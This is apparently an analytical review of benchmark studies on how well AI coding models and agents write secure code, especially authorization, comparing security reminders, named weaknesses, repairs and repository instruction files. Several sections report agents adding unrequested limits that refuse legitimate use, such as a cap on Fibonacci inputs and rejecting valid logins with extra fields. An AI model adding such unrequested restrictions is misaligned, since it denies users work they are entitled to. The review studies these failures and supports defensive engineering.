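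The researchers then compared the three prompts on the stronger models. The generic reminder considerably helped o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but made no significant difference to the others. Naming the weaknesses gave every model compared its highest correct-and-secure rate, although it generally reduced the number of programs that worked.

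*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, a model Google released in 2026, on the 308 BaxBench tasks in Python, JavaScript and Go. Its system, BRACE, had a model predict the likely weaknesses from the task description and added those to the prompt instead of the official list of weaknesses.

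| Prompt | Working programs | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 203 (65.9%) | 104 (33.8%) |
| Generic reminder | 199 (64.6%) | 115 (37.3%) |
| Predicted weaknesses | 191 (62.0%) | 130 (42.2%) |

The generic reminder added only 11 secure programs, which could be chance. The predicted weaknesses added 26, at the cost of 12 working programs.

### What the reminders did for authorization

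Ten of the 28 BaxBench scenarios include exploits for improper access control (CWE-284) or incorrect authorization (CWE-863). These scenarios account for 140 of the 392 tasks (36%), but fewer tasks really test authorization. In the file-search and video-frame scenarios, access-control exploits succeeded at the same rates as path-traversal exploits under all three prompts, so they are probably the same attacks counted twice. In five other scenarios, the access-control and authorization exploits succeeded against at most 2% of the working programs under any prompt, so reminders could improve almost nothing.

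The table lists the remaining three scenarios, along with four exploits for other weaknesses. Each percentage is the share of working programs that the exploit broke, with all 11 models combined.

| Scenario and weakness | No reminder | Generic reminder | Named weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailing list: incorrect authorization | 68% | 57% | 43% |
| Secret storage: improper access control | 51% | 48% | 37% |
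| Image sharing: improper access control | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Song downloads: path traversal | 73% | 53% | 8% |
| Calculator: code injection | 46% | 23% | 4% |
| Wiki: cross-site scripting | 82% | 45% | 10% |
| Text from zip files: overloading the server | 83% | 81% | 78% |

Naming the weakness cut the rates of path traversal, code injection and cross-site scripting by about 90%, but cut the rates of the three access-control weaknesses by only 19% to 37%. Even when the model was given the weakness's name and description, 43% of the working mailing-list programs still had it.

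Individual models' results show a similar contrast. With the generic reminder, path traversal became less common in the programs of 10 of the 11 models. Incorrect authorization became less common for four models and more common for five. Improper access control, which includes the attacks probably counted twice, fell for five and rose for four. Many of these changes are small enough to be noise, but they don't suggest that the generic reminder reliably improved authorization.

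The calculator example shows why naming a weakness can be enough to prevent it in some cases. Without a security instruction, Qwen2.5 72B passed the user's text to Python's `eval`, which runs it as code, so an attacker could send a command instead of a sum. With security instructions, the same model wrote a program that accepted only numbers and arithmetic operators. The model was already able to write the safe version, and the same fix would be right for any calculator.

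The name and description of the incorrect authorization weakness don't specify which policy the code should enforce. A mailing list might let anyone remove an address, or it might require proof that the request came from the address's owner. Code that implements the wrong policy perfectly can still fail the exploit test.

Missing rules probably don't explain all the access-control failures. In the secret-storage scenario, exploits for incorrect authorization almost never succeeded under any prompt, while exploits for improper access control succeeded against about half of the programs. "Improper access control" is a very broad label that can cover login failures as well as missing authorization checks. Naming a weakness can also fail to prevent it outside authorization, as in the zip-file result, where the model may have needed to know how large a file the service should accept.

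The table also mostly describes older, non-reasoning models. Vero and colleagues ran eight such models ten times per task, but ran the three reasoning models only once per task. The rates also include only working programs, so the percentages for different prompts are based on different sets of programs.

### Why naming the tested weaknesses gives an upper bound

The named-weakness reminder gives an upper bound because Vero and colleagues listed exactly the weaknesses their exploits would test, and a developer asking for a new program has no such list.

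Even capable models have difficulty predicting the list. Xu and colleagues gave six models 119 tasks from another benchmark, CWEval, and asked which weaknesses might arise. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, included the tested weakness in its first three guesses for 69 tasks (58%). Some of its misses were close, such as naming SQL injection when the benchmark used the broader category that contains it. BRACE's results on BaxBench are therefore a better guide than the official list to what a developer could gain by naming weaknesses.

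However, the upper bound applies only to prompts that name weaknesses. A developer could write "Only the person who stored a secret may read it", which contains information that no weakness description has. For authorization, a prompt with the right rules might therefore exceed the upper bound, but Vero and colleagues did not test one.

They did test a more general kind of precision by comparing exact endpoint descriptions with plain-language versions of the same scenarios. Across three models, the exact descriptions raised the share of working programs by 5.8 to 9.6 percentage points and the share that were both working and secure by 1.9 to 3.9 points. Clearer requirements helped a little with security even without a reminder, mostly because more programs worked.

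### Adding features to existing projects

BaxBench asks models to write programs from scratch, but developers often ask an agent to extend existing software. SusVibes, which Zhao and colleagues released in December 2025, tests this with 186 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each project, a programmer wrote a feature with a security flaw and later fixed it. The researchers return the project to its flawed state, delete the feature and ask an agent to write it again. The request describes what the feature should do without mentioning the flaw. One set of tests checks that the feature works, and another checks for the original flaw.

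Zhao and colleagues combined three agent frameworks with four models. Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-agent framework had the highest rate of working solutions, at 57.0%, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure. Gemini 3 Pro in SWE-agent had the highest rate of solutions that were both working and secure, at 12.9%.

All of these runs already included a generic reminder to follow "best security practices", so SusVibes tests the effect of adding more specific guidance, not whether a generic reminder is better than none. Zhao and colleagues tried two variations with Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent. In one, they named the weakness that the tests would check. In the other, they gave the agent a list of all 79 weakness types in the benchmark and told it to choose the most relevant ones before coding.

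| Added to the generic reminder | Working solutions | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 106 (57.0%) | 22 (11.8%) |
| The tested weakness | 103 (55.4%) | 28 (15.1%) |
| Weaknesses that the agent chose | 93 (50.0%) | 27 (14.5%) |

Naming the tested weakness raised security by 3.3 percentage points and lowered functional correctness by 1.6 points. The 7-point drop in functional correctness that Zhao and colleagues emphasize occurred only when the agent had to choose the weakness itself. The two security gains amount to six and five tasks, so they could easily be due to chance.

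The agent chose 7.2 weakness types per task, although the average task has 1.1. Even in its correct and secure solutions, it had identified just two thirds of the right types. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it concentrated on security and neglected the functional requirements. The extra work of reading the list and saving its choices in a file may also have distracted it.

Fourteen of the 79 weakness types in SusVibes belong to OWASP's broken access control category. These fourteen include IDOR and incorrect authorization, but also path traversal and cross-site request forgery. Zhao and colleagues do not say how many tasks each type has, so the share of SusVibes that concerns authorization is unknown.

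*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), originally called SecureAgentBench, is another benchmark built from existing projects, but it has no authorization tasks. Its 105 tasks come from C and C++ projects and all involve memory safety, such as preventing a program from writing past the end of the space set aside for its data. The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote correct and secure code for 23.8% of the tasks. The effect of a security instruction on these tasks would not show whether an agent can work out who may open an invoice.

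### Larger gains from one sentence

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) compared prompts with no reminder to prompts with a generic one, which SusVibes did not do. It turned each of 150 real vulnerabilities, from projects in seven languages, into three tasks for an agent: filling in missing functions, rewriting whole files, and rebuilding a large part of the project. Without a reminder, Claude Fable 5, the best of the six models, produced working and secure code for 25.1% of the 450 tasks.

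The researchers then repeated all 450 tasks with four of the models, adding a sentence that asked for the code to be "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Working: without reminder | Working: with reminder | Working and secure: without | Working and secure: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 87.6% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
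| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 91.8% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 70.4% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

Three models improved by 15.6 to 21.5 points, which is too much to be chance, and their code worked about as often as before. DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly improved, so the effect of the same sentence varies a lot even among 2026 models.

Access control accounts for 24 of the 150 vulnerabilities. Without the reminder, the six models together produced working and secure code for 18.3% of these tasks, only slightly below the overall rate of about 21%. Wu and colleagues group access control with other weaknesses whose fix depends on a policy missing from the request, and conclude that models almost never secure code against them. This is an exaggeration for access control, but it is true of information exposure (0.7%) and of server-side request forgery (2.4%), in which an attacker gets the server to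 fetch an address it should refuse.

With the reminder, the three models that improved reached about 50% on memory safety, path handling and deserialization (converting stored or transmitted data back into a program's objects). Scores on information exposure and server-side request forgery stayed among the lowest. Wu and colleagues explain that a reminder does not make the agent consider which data to withhold or which destinations to refuse. The same reasoning should apply to access rules, but they do not single out access control when they discuss results with the reminder.

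### Why the gains differ

Andročec proposed that security requirements help more when an agent chooses the defaults for a new application than when it changes an existing one. Wu and colleagues found that one generic sentence produced large gains in existing projects, which is evidence against Andročec's proposal as a general explanation.

Existing code may still make flaws more likely. When they had to rebuild more of the project, all six models produced working code less often, but the share of code that was both working and secure stayed level or rose for each. GPT-5.6-Sol's share reached almost a third on the largest tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in old code tends to reproduce the flawed design around it, whereas an agent rebuilding a module can choose its own checks. If so, a reminder may be especially useful when an agent is filling a gap, but testing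 that would require comparing the reminder's effect on the smallest and largest tasks.

The difference between SusVibes and Wu and colleagues' benchmark probably comes more from the starting prompt and the models. The starting prompt in SusVibes already included a generic reminder, so any improvement from the reminder was part of the baseline. SusVibes tested named weaknesses only on Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from May 2025. The effect of a generic reminder also varied by model in the original BaxBench results, where only the reasoning models responded to it.

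An agent working on an existing project may also find the relevant rule in the code. In one SusVibes task, the agent had to restore the part of a web library that loads a user's session, the stored data that keeps a person logged in. The library had a setting for a session's maximum age. The agent, SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote code that stored this setting and read the session's creation time but never compared the two. Someone with an old copy of a login cookie could therefore keep using it after it should have expired. The agent had the information it needed, since the repository contained the rule and the agent's code already handled both values.

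Wu and colleagues' security experts found several other causes when they audited 120 failed attempts, 20 from each model. GLM-5.3 tended to allow everything when the specification was ambiguous, and it sometimes wrote checks that its code never called. Kimi-K3 treated the list of required functions as complete and left out everything else. A developer using a model like Kimi-K3 might get better results by writing an access rule as a required feature than by asking for security in general, though the researchers did not test this.

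Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced a project's published code from memory, including the flaw. Because 115 of the 150 vulnerabilities are public, a reminder might improve results by leading a model to recall the corrected version instead of the flawed one. Such recall wouldn't help with a private application whose access rules the model has never seen.

None of these benchmarks tests the same authorization task both with and without the relevant rule in the repository, so their results can't show whether a model failed to find the rule or found it and failed to apply it.

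### Relevant and random weaknesses

A list of weaknesses could help because it identifies the right problem or because more text about security makes the model more careful. Xu and colleagues tested this by replacing BRACE's predicted weaknesses with the same number of random ones from the same catalogue, in the same format. The target models were four small open ones from the Qwen and Gemma families, and the tasks were 142 short requests in each of C++, Java and Python from a collection called CyberNative. The table shows the average share of answers that a classifier judged safe, including results for six commercial models where they were tested.

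| Added to the request | Four small open models | Six commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Generic reminder | 33.9% | 84.3% |
| Random weaknesses, with descriptions and fixes | 44.2% | not tested |
| Relevant weaknesses, names only | 88.0% | not tested |
| Relevant weaknesses, with descriptions and fixes | 91.2% | 95.4% |

Prompts listing random weaknesses did somewhat better than the generic reminder, so additional security text may have some effect of its own. However, those prompts also included an instruction to apply the listed fixes, and occasionally a random weakness was relevant. Listing relevant weaknesses instead had a much larger effect, adding another 47 percentage points on average. It did better than listing random ones for every combination of model and language.

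For stronger models, most of the benefit came from the generic reminder. The commercial models, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, produced safe code for 21.8% of the requests with no reminder and 84.3% with the generic one. BRACE added only 11 more points.

The experiment probably overstates how much naming the relevant weakness would help in ordinary development. Some CyberNative requests explicitly ask for an unsafe function, such as one that copies text without checking whether it fits. In those cases, naming the weakness helps in an unusually direct way, by giving the model a reason to depart from the request. The grading is also imperfect, since the classifier was 95.5% accurate on examples from the collection but only 83.8% accurate on 142 model-written answers labeled by people.

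The gap between generic and relevant guidance was much smaller when Xu and colleagues ran the code. On CWEval, six open models each had ten attempts at each task. On average, they produced at least one working and secure answer for 61.9% of tasks with a generic reminder and 69.6% with BRACE. With Gemma 4 31B on BaxBench, the difference was about 5 points. Relevant guidance therefore seems to work better than a generic reminder, but the advantage may be closer to these differences than to the 57 points on CyberNative.

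Listing every possible weakness in a prompt works less well than naming the relevant ones. In tests on C++ and Java, the share of safe answers peaked when the prompt listed three to five weaknesses, then declined as the list grew. With 100 weaknesses listed, the share for C++ fell below 40%. Xu and colleagues think the irrelevant entries obscure the useful guidance.

They interpret the success of names alone as evidence that models have already learned how to avoid many weaknesses but need a cue to apply what they learned. This is plausible for a flaw like SQL injection, since the training data contains many examples of the fix. For authorization, the cue can prompt a model to compare the caller with an object's owner, which helps if the model would otherwise omit that check. But the training data cannot contain a private company's decision about who may delete its invoices. A developer who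 adds "Avoid incorrect authorization (CWE-863)" to a request for the invoice service might get a check on every endpoint, including one that lets customers delete their own invoices even if the company doesn't allow that.

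## Stricter code that refuses legitimate requests

Prompts that ask for security can also lead models to write code that refuses people who should have access. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao) found that existing techniques for making models' code more secure often damage its functionality.

*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, a study of how well models fix known flaws, defines over-restriction by comparing two decisions about each request *q*. P(q) is the decision that the application's designers intend, and P_impl(q) is the decision that the code makes. The over-restriction set is then

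`Over = { q : P(q) = allow and P_impl(q) = deny }`

In the faulty invoice program, this set contains the administrator's requests to read and update invoices. A tester who doesn't know P can't tell that refusing them is an error, because an unauthorized user should get the same 403.

Security tests alone also miss over-restriction, because a program passes if the attack fails, no matter how the program blocked it. *DualGauge* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 307 short programming tasks, therefore pairs security tests with functional tests based on the same task descriptions. In each of three programming languages, the strongest model passed every security and functional test on fewer than 15% of the tasks.

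### Security requirements supplied before coding

Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, used DualGauge and BaxBench to measure the effect of giving a model security requirements before it writes code. For each task, a server matched words in the task description to a security manual Farinha had written and returned a list of requirements, such as "general validation of external input". The list was more specific to the task than a generic reminder, but it didn't specify who may do what in the application.

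In the first experiment, Claude Code running Opus 4.7 wrote programs for 59 DualGauge tasks with and without the access-control requirements in the prompt. GPT-4o judged nearly all the test results.

| DualGauge, 59 tasks | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all security tests | 26 (44.1%) | 46 (78.0%) |
| Passed all functional tests | 25 (42.4%) | 20 (33.9%) |
| Passed all tests of both kinds | 12 (20.3%) | 18 (30.5%) |

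The security gain is too large to be chance, since 23 tasks improved and only 3 got worse. The functional loss is less certain, since 9 tasks got worse and 4 improved. The largest security gains were in path traversal, cross-site scripting and log injection (inserting false entries into a program's log), none of which depends on an application's access rules.

A fault in the experiment showed that a program can pass every security test without even starting. At first, 22 of the 59 programs written with the requirements failed to start because DualGauge's software had inserted a line of code in the wrong place. The judge still found that 44 of the 59 passed every security test. Only 37 programs had started, so at least 7 of those 44 had not. Farinha fixed the fault and reran the tests, which raised the number passing both kinds of test from 11 to 18.

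A program can also be too strict without failing any test. One task asked for a function that returns the *n*th Fibonacci number. When the prompt included the requirements, the agent added a limit of 100,000 and rejected any larger *n* as "Invalid input." The limit protects the server from requests such as *n* = 10¹⁵, which kept the version written without the requirements running until the test system stopped it after 60 seconds. But the task set no maximum, and a user who asked for the 200,000th number, which an ordinary computer can calculate in seconds, would get an error. Both versions passed all 12 tests, so the score didn't reflect the protection or the refusal.

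### Fewer working programs on BaxBench

In the direct-call BaxBench run, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote each of 28 applications in a single reply. A separate agent had already selected the relevant requirements and added them to the prompt. Farinha compared the results with those from BaxBench's plain prompt and from its reminder that names weaknesses.

| BaxBench, 28 applications | Plain prompt | Farinha's requirements | Named weaknesses |
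|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 26 | 21 | 27 |
| Working and secure | 17 | 18 | 23 |
| Security tests could not all finish | 5 | 10 | 7 |

Farinha emphasizes that 86% of the working applications were secure with his requirements, compared with 65% with the plain prompt. But the requirements also reduced the number of working applications, so the two percentages are based on different totals. Out of 28 applications, only one more was both working and secure with the requirements than with the plain prompt.

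He also had Claude Code write the applications, once in each of two frameworks. The number of working applications again fell by five in both, from 23 to 18 and from 24 to 19. The number that were both working and secure fell from 16 to 15 and from 18 to 16. The repeated loss of five suggests a real effect, although the runs used the same 28 scenarios, so they are not independent.

### A valid login with an extra field

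In one scenario, the application lets people register and log in. According to the specification, a login request has two fields, email and password. The text that the selecting agent added to the prompt recommended "rejection of unknown fields", and the model followed it. The relevant code, slightly shortened, is:

```python
class LoginRequest(BaseModel):
    model_config = ConfigDict(extra="forbid")   # refuse any field not listed below
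    email: EmailStr
    password: str
```

BaxBench's functional test registers a user called John Doe and then logs in by sending the same data again:

```json
{"email": "user1@example.com", "password": "pass1", "name": "John Doe"}
```

The code refuses a login request with the correct email and password because the request still contains the name from registration. It does this before comparing the password with the stored one. It also answers every badly formed login request with a 401, the status for a failed login, so the user would probably think the password was wrong.

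This is a minor over-restriction. BaxBench's specifications use the OpenAPI format, which permits undeclared fields unless the specification forbids them. The login code didn't need the name and could safely have ignored it. Rejecting extra fields makes more sense on an endpoint that copies whatever it receives into a user's record, where a customer could add `"is_admin": true`.

The refusal also stopped one of the three security tests, which starts by logging in with the same data. The test received a 401 and produced no result, so Farinha recorded the application's security as not assessed. The version written from the plain prompt accepted the login, and none of the attacks on it succeeded.

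### Strict programs and weak test data

In the direct-call run with the requirements, six applications failed that had worked with the plain prompt, and one worked that had failed. Farinha attributes four of the six failures to strictness and two to coding errors. The four strict programs differ in how reasonable their refusals were.

| What the application did | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Refused a login with an undeclared field | Over-restriction |
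| Refused a request that did not declare its data format | Debatable, since the server may be able to recognize the format |
| Required passwords of at least 8 characters, while the test used `pass1` | Reasonable, and the test used a weak password |
| Refused to start with the 11-character secret that BaxBench supplied | Reasonable, and the test used a weak secret |
| Rejected every valid expression | Coding error |
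| Used a password-hashing library that was not installed | Coding error |

An application that refused to start with a weak secret would have prevented some of the forged logins described earlier, in which attackers guessed the signing key. This restriction would not affect a company that deployed the application with a long random secret. By contrast, the validator's rule, which nobody had requested, rejected every valid expression and made the feature useless.

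To find out how much the weak test data mattered, Farinha retested the applications that Claude Code had written. He used longer passwords and secrets, and card numbers that passed the standard checksum. In one framework, the prompt with requirements had originally led to one fewer working and secure application than the plain prompt, but in the retest it led to three more, 20 to 17. In the other, it had led to two fewer, and the retest was a tie at 19. The weak data seems to explain the deficit, but he chose these changes after seeing the results, and the remaining differences could easily be chance.

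On DualGauge, it was harder to tell whether the program or the test was at fault. Of the 23 tasks that newly passed every security test, 17 failed at least one functional test. Farinha attributes 7 of these failures to security requirements that the tests didn't account for, 4 to tests that required unstated details, 4 to the test system and 2 to coding errors. He could cite a published source that supported the program over the test for only one of the first 7. He calls the other 6 "defensible practices", but a customer might well consider some of them too restrictive.

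Farinha made these judgments alone, and he had also built the manual and the server under test. No outside experts had reviewed the manual's content. He finalized the requirements before using either benchmark, and he published the generated programs and his reasons for each judgment. But he revised the instructions for using the server through seven versions during a day of trial runs that included 33 of the 59 DualGauge tasks.

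The benchmarks' tests also missed many of the added restrictions. Of the 28 direct-call applications written with the requirements, a text search found limits on requests or resources in 16 and code that locks an account after failed logins in 5. It found neither in the applications written from the plain prompt. Account locking slows password guessing, but it can also let an attacker lock out a customer by repeatedly entering the wrong password.

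These examples mostly concern input validation, or checks on the form of a request. Authorization code could similarly refuse legitimate requests from administrators if a developer stated an ownership rule without its exception for them. Farinha did not test whether authorized roles kept their access, so his figures don't measure how often this happens.

### A role-based application with no first account

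*Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends* (Khan, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Turku, examined authorization more directly. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote the server side of five applications five times, without any security guidance. One application was a document manager with role rules, which the models wrote 15 times in total.

The task description for the document manager had three sentences. The first two were "Implement a document management system with three roles: Admin, Editor, and Viewer." and "Admins can delete documents, Editors can update them, and Viewers can only read." The third was a request for endpoints for "these actions". The rest of the prompt specified the programming tools and the files to return.

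The rules leave several cases open:

| Role | Read | Update | Delete | Create a document | Create an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admin | implied | open | allow | open | open |
| Editor | implied | allow | open | open | open |
| Viewer | allow | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

In the Viewer's row, the word "only" is all that rules out other actions. A model that read the other rules as if they also said "only" would stop administrators from updating documents, which most administrators would expect to be able to do. The prompt also doesn't explain how anyone gets an account, although every role rule depends on knowing who the caller is.

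Khan reports that all three models reserved account creation for administrators and offered no public registration. In the style of the invoice service, the code would look like this:

```python
@app.post("/users")
@login_required
def create_user():
    if not current_user.is_admin:
        abort(403)
    return add_user(request.json)      # unreachable until an administrator exists
```

If the application starts with no accounts, nobody can log in to create the first one. The role check is correct, and every attack on a protected endpoint would fail. But every legitimate request to those endpoints would also fail, so the rate of wrongly refused requests would be 100%.

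Khan tested the programs with Schemathesis, a scanner that generates requests from an application's description of its endpoints. The scanner could not log in to any of the 15 document managers, so it tested only what users can reach without logging in. It found 16 problems in them, the fewest for any of the five tasks, even though the document managers had the most endpoints on average.

At one point Khan treats the low number as a sign that the access checks worked, but he later attributes it to the scanner being locked out. The second explanation is more convincing because 52 of the 107 flaws he confirmed from static scans, which don't require a login, were in the document managers. Logging in might still not have revealed over-restriction, because he counted a refusal on a private endpoint as expected behavior and his method couldn't detect when an administrator was wrongly refused.

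### Was everyone locked out?

Khan's other findings show that a person could log in to at least some of the document managers. More than three quarters of the 52 flaws were hard-coded credentials, and Khan reports that models consistently wrote administrators' credentials into the startup code, with lines such as `admin_password = "secret"`. A program that creates an administrator this way has a first account, which anyone who reads the code can use. Khan deliberately gave the scanner no accounts, so it could be locked out of a program that a person could enter. The number of programs with such an administrator is unknown because his category of hard-coded credentials also includes database passwords and signing keys.

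The manual review also contradicts the claim that only administrators could create accounts. Khan found that callers could choose their own role when creating an account in two of GPT-5.2's programs and one of DeepSeek's. The DeepSeek code he reproduces doesn't require a login for this, so a stranger could register as an administrator. Rejecting unknown fields would not have prevented this, because the model had declared `role` as a normal field of the registration request.

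Another of GPT-5.2's programs may have locked everyone out. It identified callers by a secret key, the static scanners found no hard-coded credentials in it, and Khan doesn't describe an open registration endpoint. But the model could have put a first user in the database file, so even this case is uncertain. The figure of 15 out of 15 therefore describes the scanner's access, and probably far fewer programs locked everyone out.

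Without a rule about accounts, a model could write a program that has no first administrator and so refuses everyone, or one that gives everyone full access by letting callers choose their role. A developer could prevent both errors by adding, "On first start, create one administrator from the server's settings; after that, only administrators may create accounts."

### Testing for IDOR without an ownership rule

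Khan selected six of the document managers for manual testing, the three with the fewest scanner findings and the three with the most. GPT-5.2 wrote three of them, DeepSeek two and Gemini one. He tested for IDOR by changing the identifier in a request to try to reach another user's resource. He also tried to forge login tokens with a higher role where the code revealed the signing key.

All six programs were vulnerable. They had 14 confirmed flaws in total, but Khan does not say how many came from the IDOR test. Some clearly had other causes. For example, one program read a huge request into memory before checking who had sent it, so a stranger could crash the server.

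The IDOR test is also hard to interpret because the prompt, like Datadog's, contains no ownership rule. The prompt allows a Viewer to open a colleague's document, so a program that refused would break the prompt's rule but pass the test.

Khan concludes that Gemini tended to fail safely, by prohibiting valid actions instead of allowing forbidden ones. Across all five tasks, Schemathesis found 43 problems in Gemini's programs and 66 in DeepSeek's. But Gemini wrote far fewer endpoints, an average of 4.2 per program compared with DeepSeek's 7.6. Gemini therefore had about 0.41 problems per endpoint and DeepSeek 0.35, so Gemini's smaller total may mostly reflect its smaller programs.

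GPT-5.2 was the strictest model by one of Khan's measures. The scanner recorded 24 problems in which a program rejected a request that matched the program's own published format. Of these, 20 were in GPT-5.2's programs and one was in Gemini's. None of the prompts mentioned security, so models sometimes write overly strict validation even when not asked for safer code.

### Repairs that stop the attack but break permitted use

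*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* asked models to fix 46 real access-control flaws, then tested the fixes for both kinds of error. The flaws came from six open-source applications, including OpenEMR, a medical records system, and Nextcloud, a file storage service. Each model received a description of the flaw and the attacker's steps, which showed which requests to block. The model still had to infer which requests to keep allowing.

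The researchers ran two kinds of test on each repair. In the attack test for unauthorized reading, they placed a random marker in the victim's record and checked whether the attacker received it. The permitted-use test checked whether someone entitled to use the same feature could do so. This test had to succeed on the original application, so a later failure would show that the repair had broken something.

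Claude Code with Opus 4.8 passed both tests in 79.0% of its attempts, and Codex with GPT-5.5 passed both in 76.8%. Eight models that had to write each repair in one reply, without exploring the code, averaged 37.7%, partly because many of their patches (files listing code changes) had formatting errors and could not be applied.

The researchers also tested those eight models with extra help, including feedback on formatting errors and, in some runs, access to the whole project. Across all the setups, 2,735 patches could be applied and built.

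| Result of the patch | Permitted use still worked | Permitted use broke |
|---|---|---|
| Attack stopped | 1,925 (70.4%) | 169 (6.2%) |
| Attack still succeeded | 588 (21.5%) | 53 (1.9%) |

Of the 2,094 patches that stopped the attack, 169 (8.1%) broke permitted use. The researchers write that a "substantial fraction" of patches sacrifice functionality to stop an attack, but their results suggest the problem is fairly modest. Patches left the attack open almost three times as often as they broke permitted use.

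Over-restriction usually came from misunderstanding who should have access, while fixing only part of the vulnerable code mostly left security holes. The researchers had a language model classify the failures, and its labels agreed with those of human experts in 96% of the cases they checked. Of the 169 patches that stopped the attack but broke permitted use, 72% had a wrong or incomplete access rule, and only 9% missed part of the vulnerable code. Of the 588 patches that kept permitted use working but left the attack open, 46% missed part of the vulnerable code.

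When the eight models could explore the whole project as well as correct formatting errors, their code stopped more attacks without refusing more legitimate users. The share of attempts that stopped the attack rose from 56.9% to 72.4%, while the share that preserved permitted use hardly changed, from 77.5% to 78.4%.

Human programmers make the same mistakes. The official fixes for 3 of the 46 flaws failed the permitted-use test. One was the OpenEMR prescription fix mentioned earlier, which locked out physicians. A user reported the problem about two months later, and the developers corrected it the next day.

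Another OpenEMR error lasted nearly two years. Patients could open other people's appointments by changing an identifier, so the developers added a check that searched for the appointment in the patient's own list. The search returned the appointment's position, or `false` if it wasn't there. Programmers usually count positions from zero, and PHP, the language of OpenEMR, treats zero as false. The same mistake in the invoice service would look like this in Python:

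```python
position = find_position(own_invoice_ids, invoice_id)   # False if not found
if not position:               # also true for position 0, the first invoice
    abort(403)
```

The code correctly blocks access to other customers' invoices, but it also blocks the first invoice on the customer's own list. A functional test that opened the second invoice would pass. The correct condition is `position is False`, which distinguishes a missing invoice from one in position zero.

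The 8.1% figure may also be too low, because the permitted-use tests focused on the feature affected by each flaw and could not cover every legitimate combination of user and action.

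## Access rules in a repository's instruction files

An access rule in a repository's instruction file can still apply after the task it was written for ends, but it helps only if the agent loads the right file and follows the rule, and if the rule still matches what the company wants.

### How the file reaches the agent

The agent's software copies the instruction file into the model's context, the text that the model works from, along with the developer's request and any code the agent opens. Products differ in which instruction files they copy. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested versions of Claude Code that loaded a subfolder's CLAUDE.md only when the agent's work involved that folder, and that ignored AGENTS.md unless the main CLAUDE.md contained the line `@AGENTS.md`.

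These details can determine whether an access rule has any effect. If the invoice company keeps its rule in `invoices/CLAUDE.md`, an agent adding a spreadsheet export under `reports/` may fetch invoices from the database without loading the rule. A team that uses both Codex and Claude Code could write a rule that only one of them loads.

A standing rule also applies to every task, including many unrelated to invoices, and shares the file with other instructions. McMillan tested whether the surrounding material affects compliance by telling Claude Code to begin every function with the comment `// @tracked`, which it never did without the instruction. Over 1,650 sessions, he varied the length of the file from 25 to 500 lines, moved the instruction around, added other files, and put a contradictory instruction in one of them. None of these changes had a detectable effect on compliance.

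Compliance fell as a session went on. Each additional function the agent wrote lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6% on average, which would take a 90% chance to about 89.5%. The decline was uneven, and the first omission typically came at the fourth function. An access rule that applies to every endpoint could fail in the same way, leaving some endpoints without the check. But an agent may omit access checks less often than comments that serve no purpose.

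Results from real projects are more mixed. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, used scripts to check agents' commits (saved sets of changes) against 2,053 instructions from the projects' instruction files. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. These figures are rough, because half the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, and only 71.3% of the scripts the researchers inspected measured compliance correctly. Only 18 of the instructions concerned security, and average compliance with those was 58.6%. The study also cannot show how often the agents would have done the same thing without the file.

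Rules can go out of date too. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 100 later changes to instruction files. Of these, 66 added instructions and at most 19 removed any. Suppose the invoice company hires accountants who need to read every invoice, but its file still ends with "refuse everyone else." An agent that follows the file will lock the accountants out of each new endpoint. A rule typed into a task prompt can also be wrong, but it doesn't carry over to the next task.

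### Where the 14.8% figure comes from

Papers on coding agents often cite the finding that 14.8% of instruction files cover security. It comes from the same study by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, who collected 2,303 files from 1,925 open-source repositories. The percentage is based on a random sample of 332 of those files, which two people labeled by topic, with a third settling their disagreements. About 49 of the sampled files covered security, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 11% to 19%. By comparison, 75.9% of the sample covered testing.

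The security label is broad, so the share of files with access rules for an application's users is probably lower. The researchers' example does contain such rules. Services in that project are open only to users in the same workspace unless a developer makes them public. Some files may also state an access rule as an ordinary feature or design decision, which the researchers could have given a different label.

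Yan (2026) used a different definition in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* and got a very different figure. Yan collected 481 CLAUDE.md files and had a language model pick out individual rules whose violation could cause a security or privacy harm. The model found at least one such rule in 201 of the files (42%). Many of these rules limit what the agent itself may do, such as pushing code only when asked, and would not help it decide who may read an invoice.

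### General guidance and project rules

Developers can copy ready-made security instructions instead of writing their own. A guide published in August by OpenSSF (2025), a foundation for open-source security, includes a long sample that covers topics from C string functions to containers. Its authorization instructions are to use "role-based access checks where appropriate", apply least privilege and enforce access control. The sample doesn't mention ownership, so an agent could follow it exactly and still write code that lets customers read each other's invoices. OpenSSF advises developers to select only the relevant parts and keep them specific.

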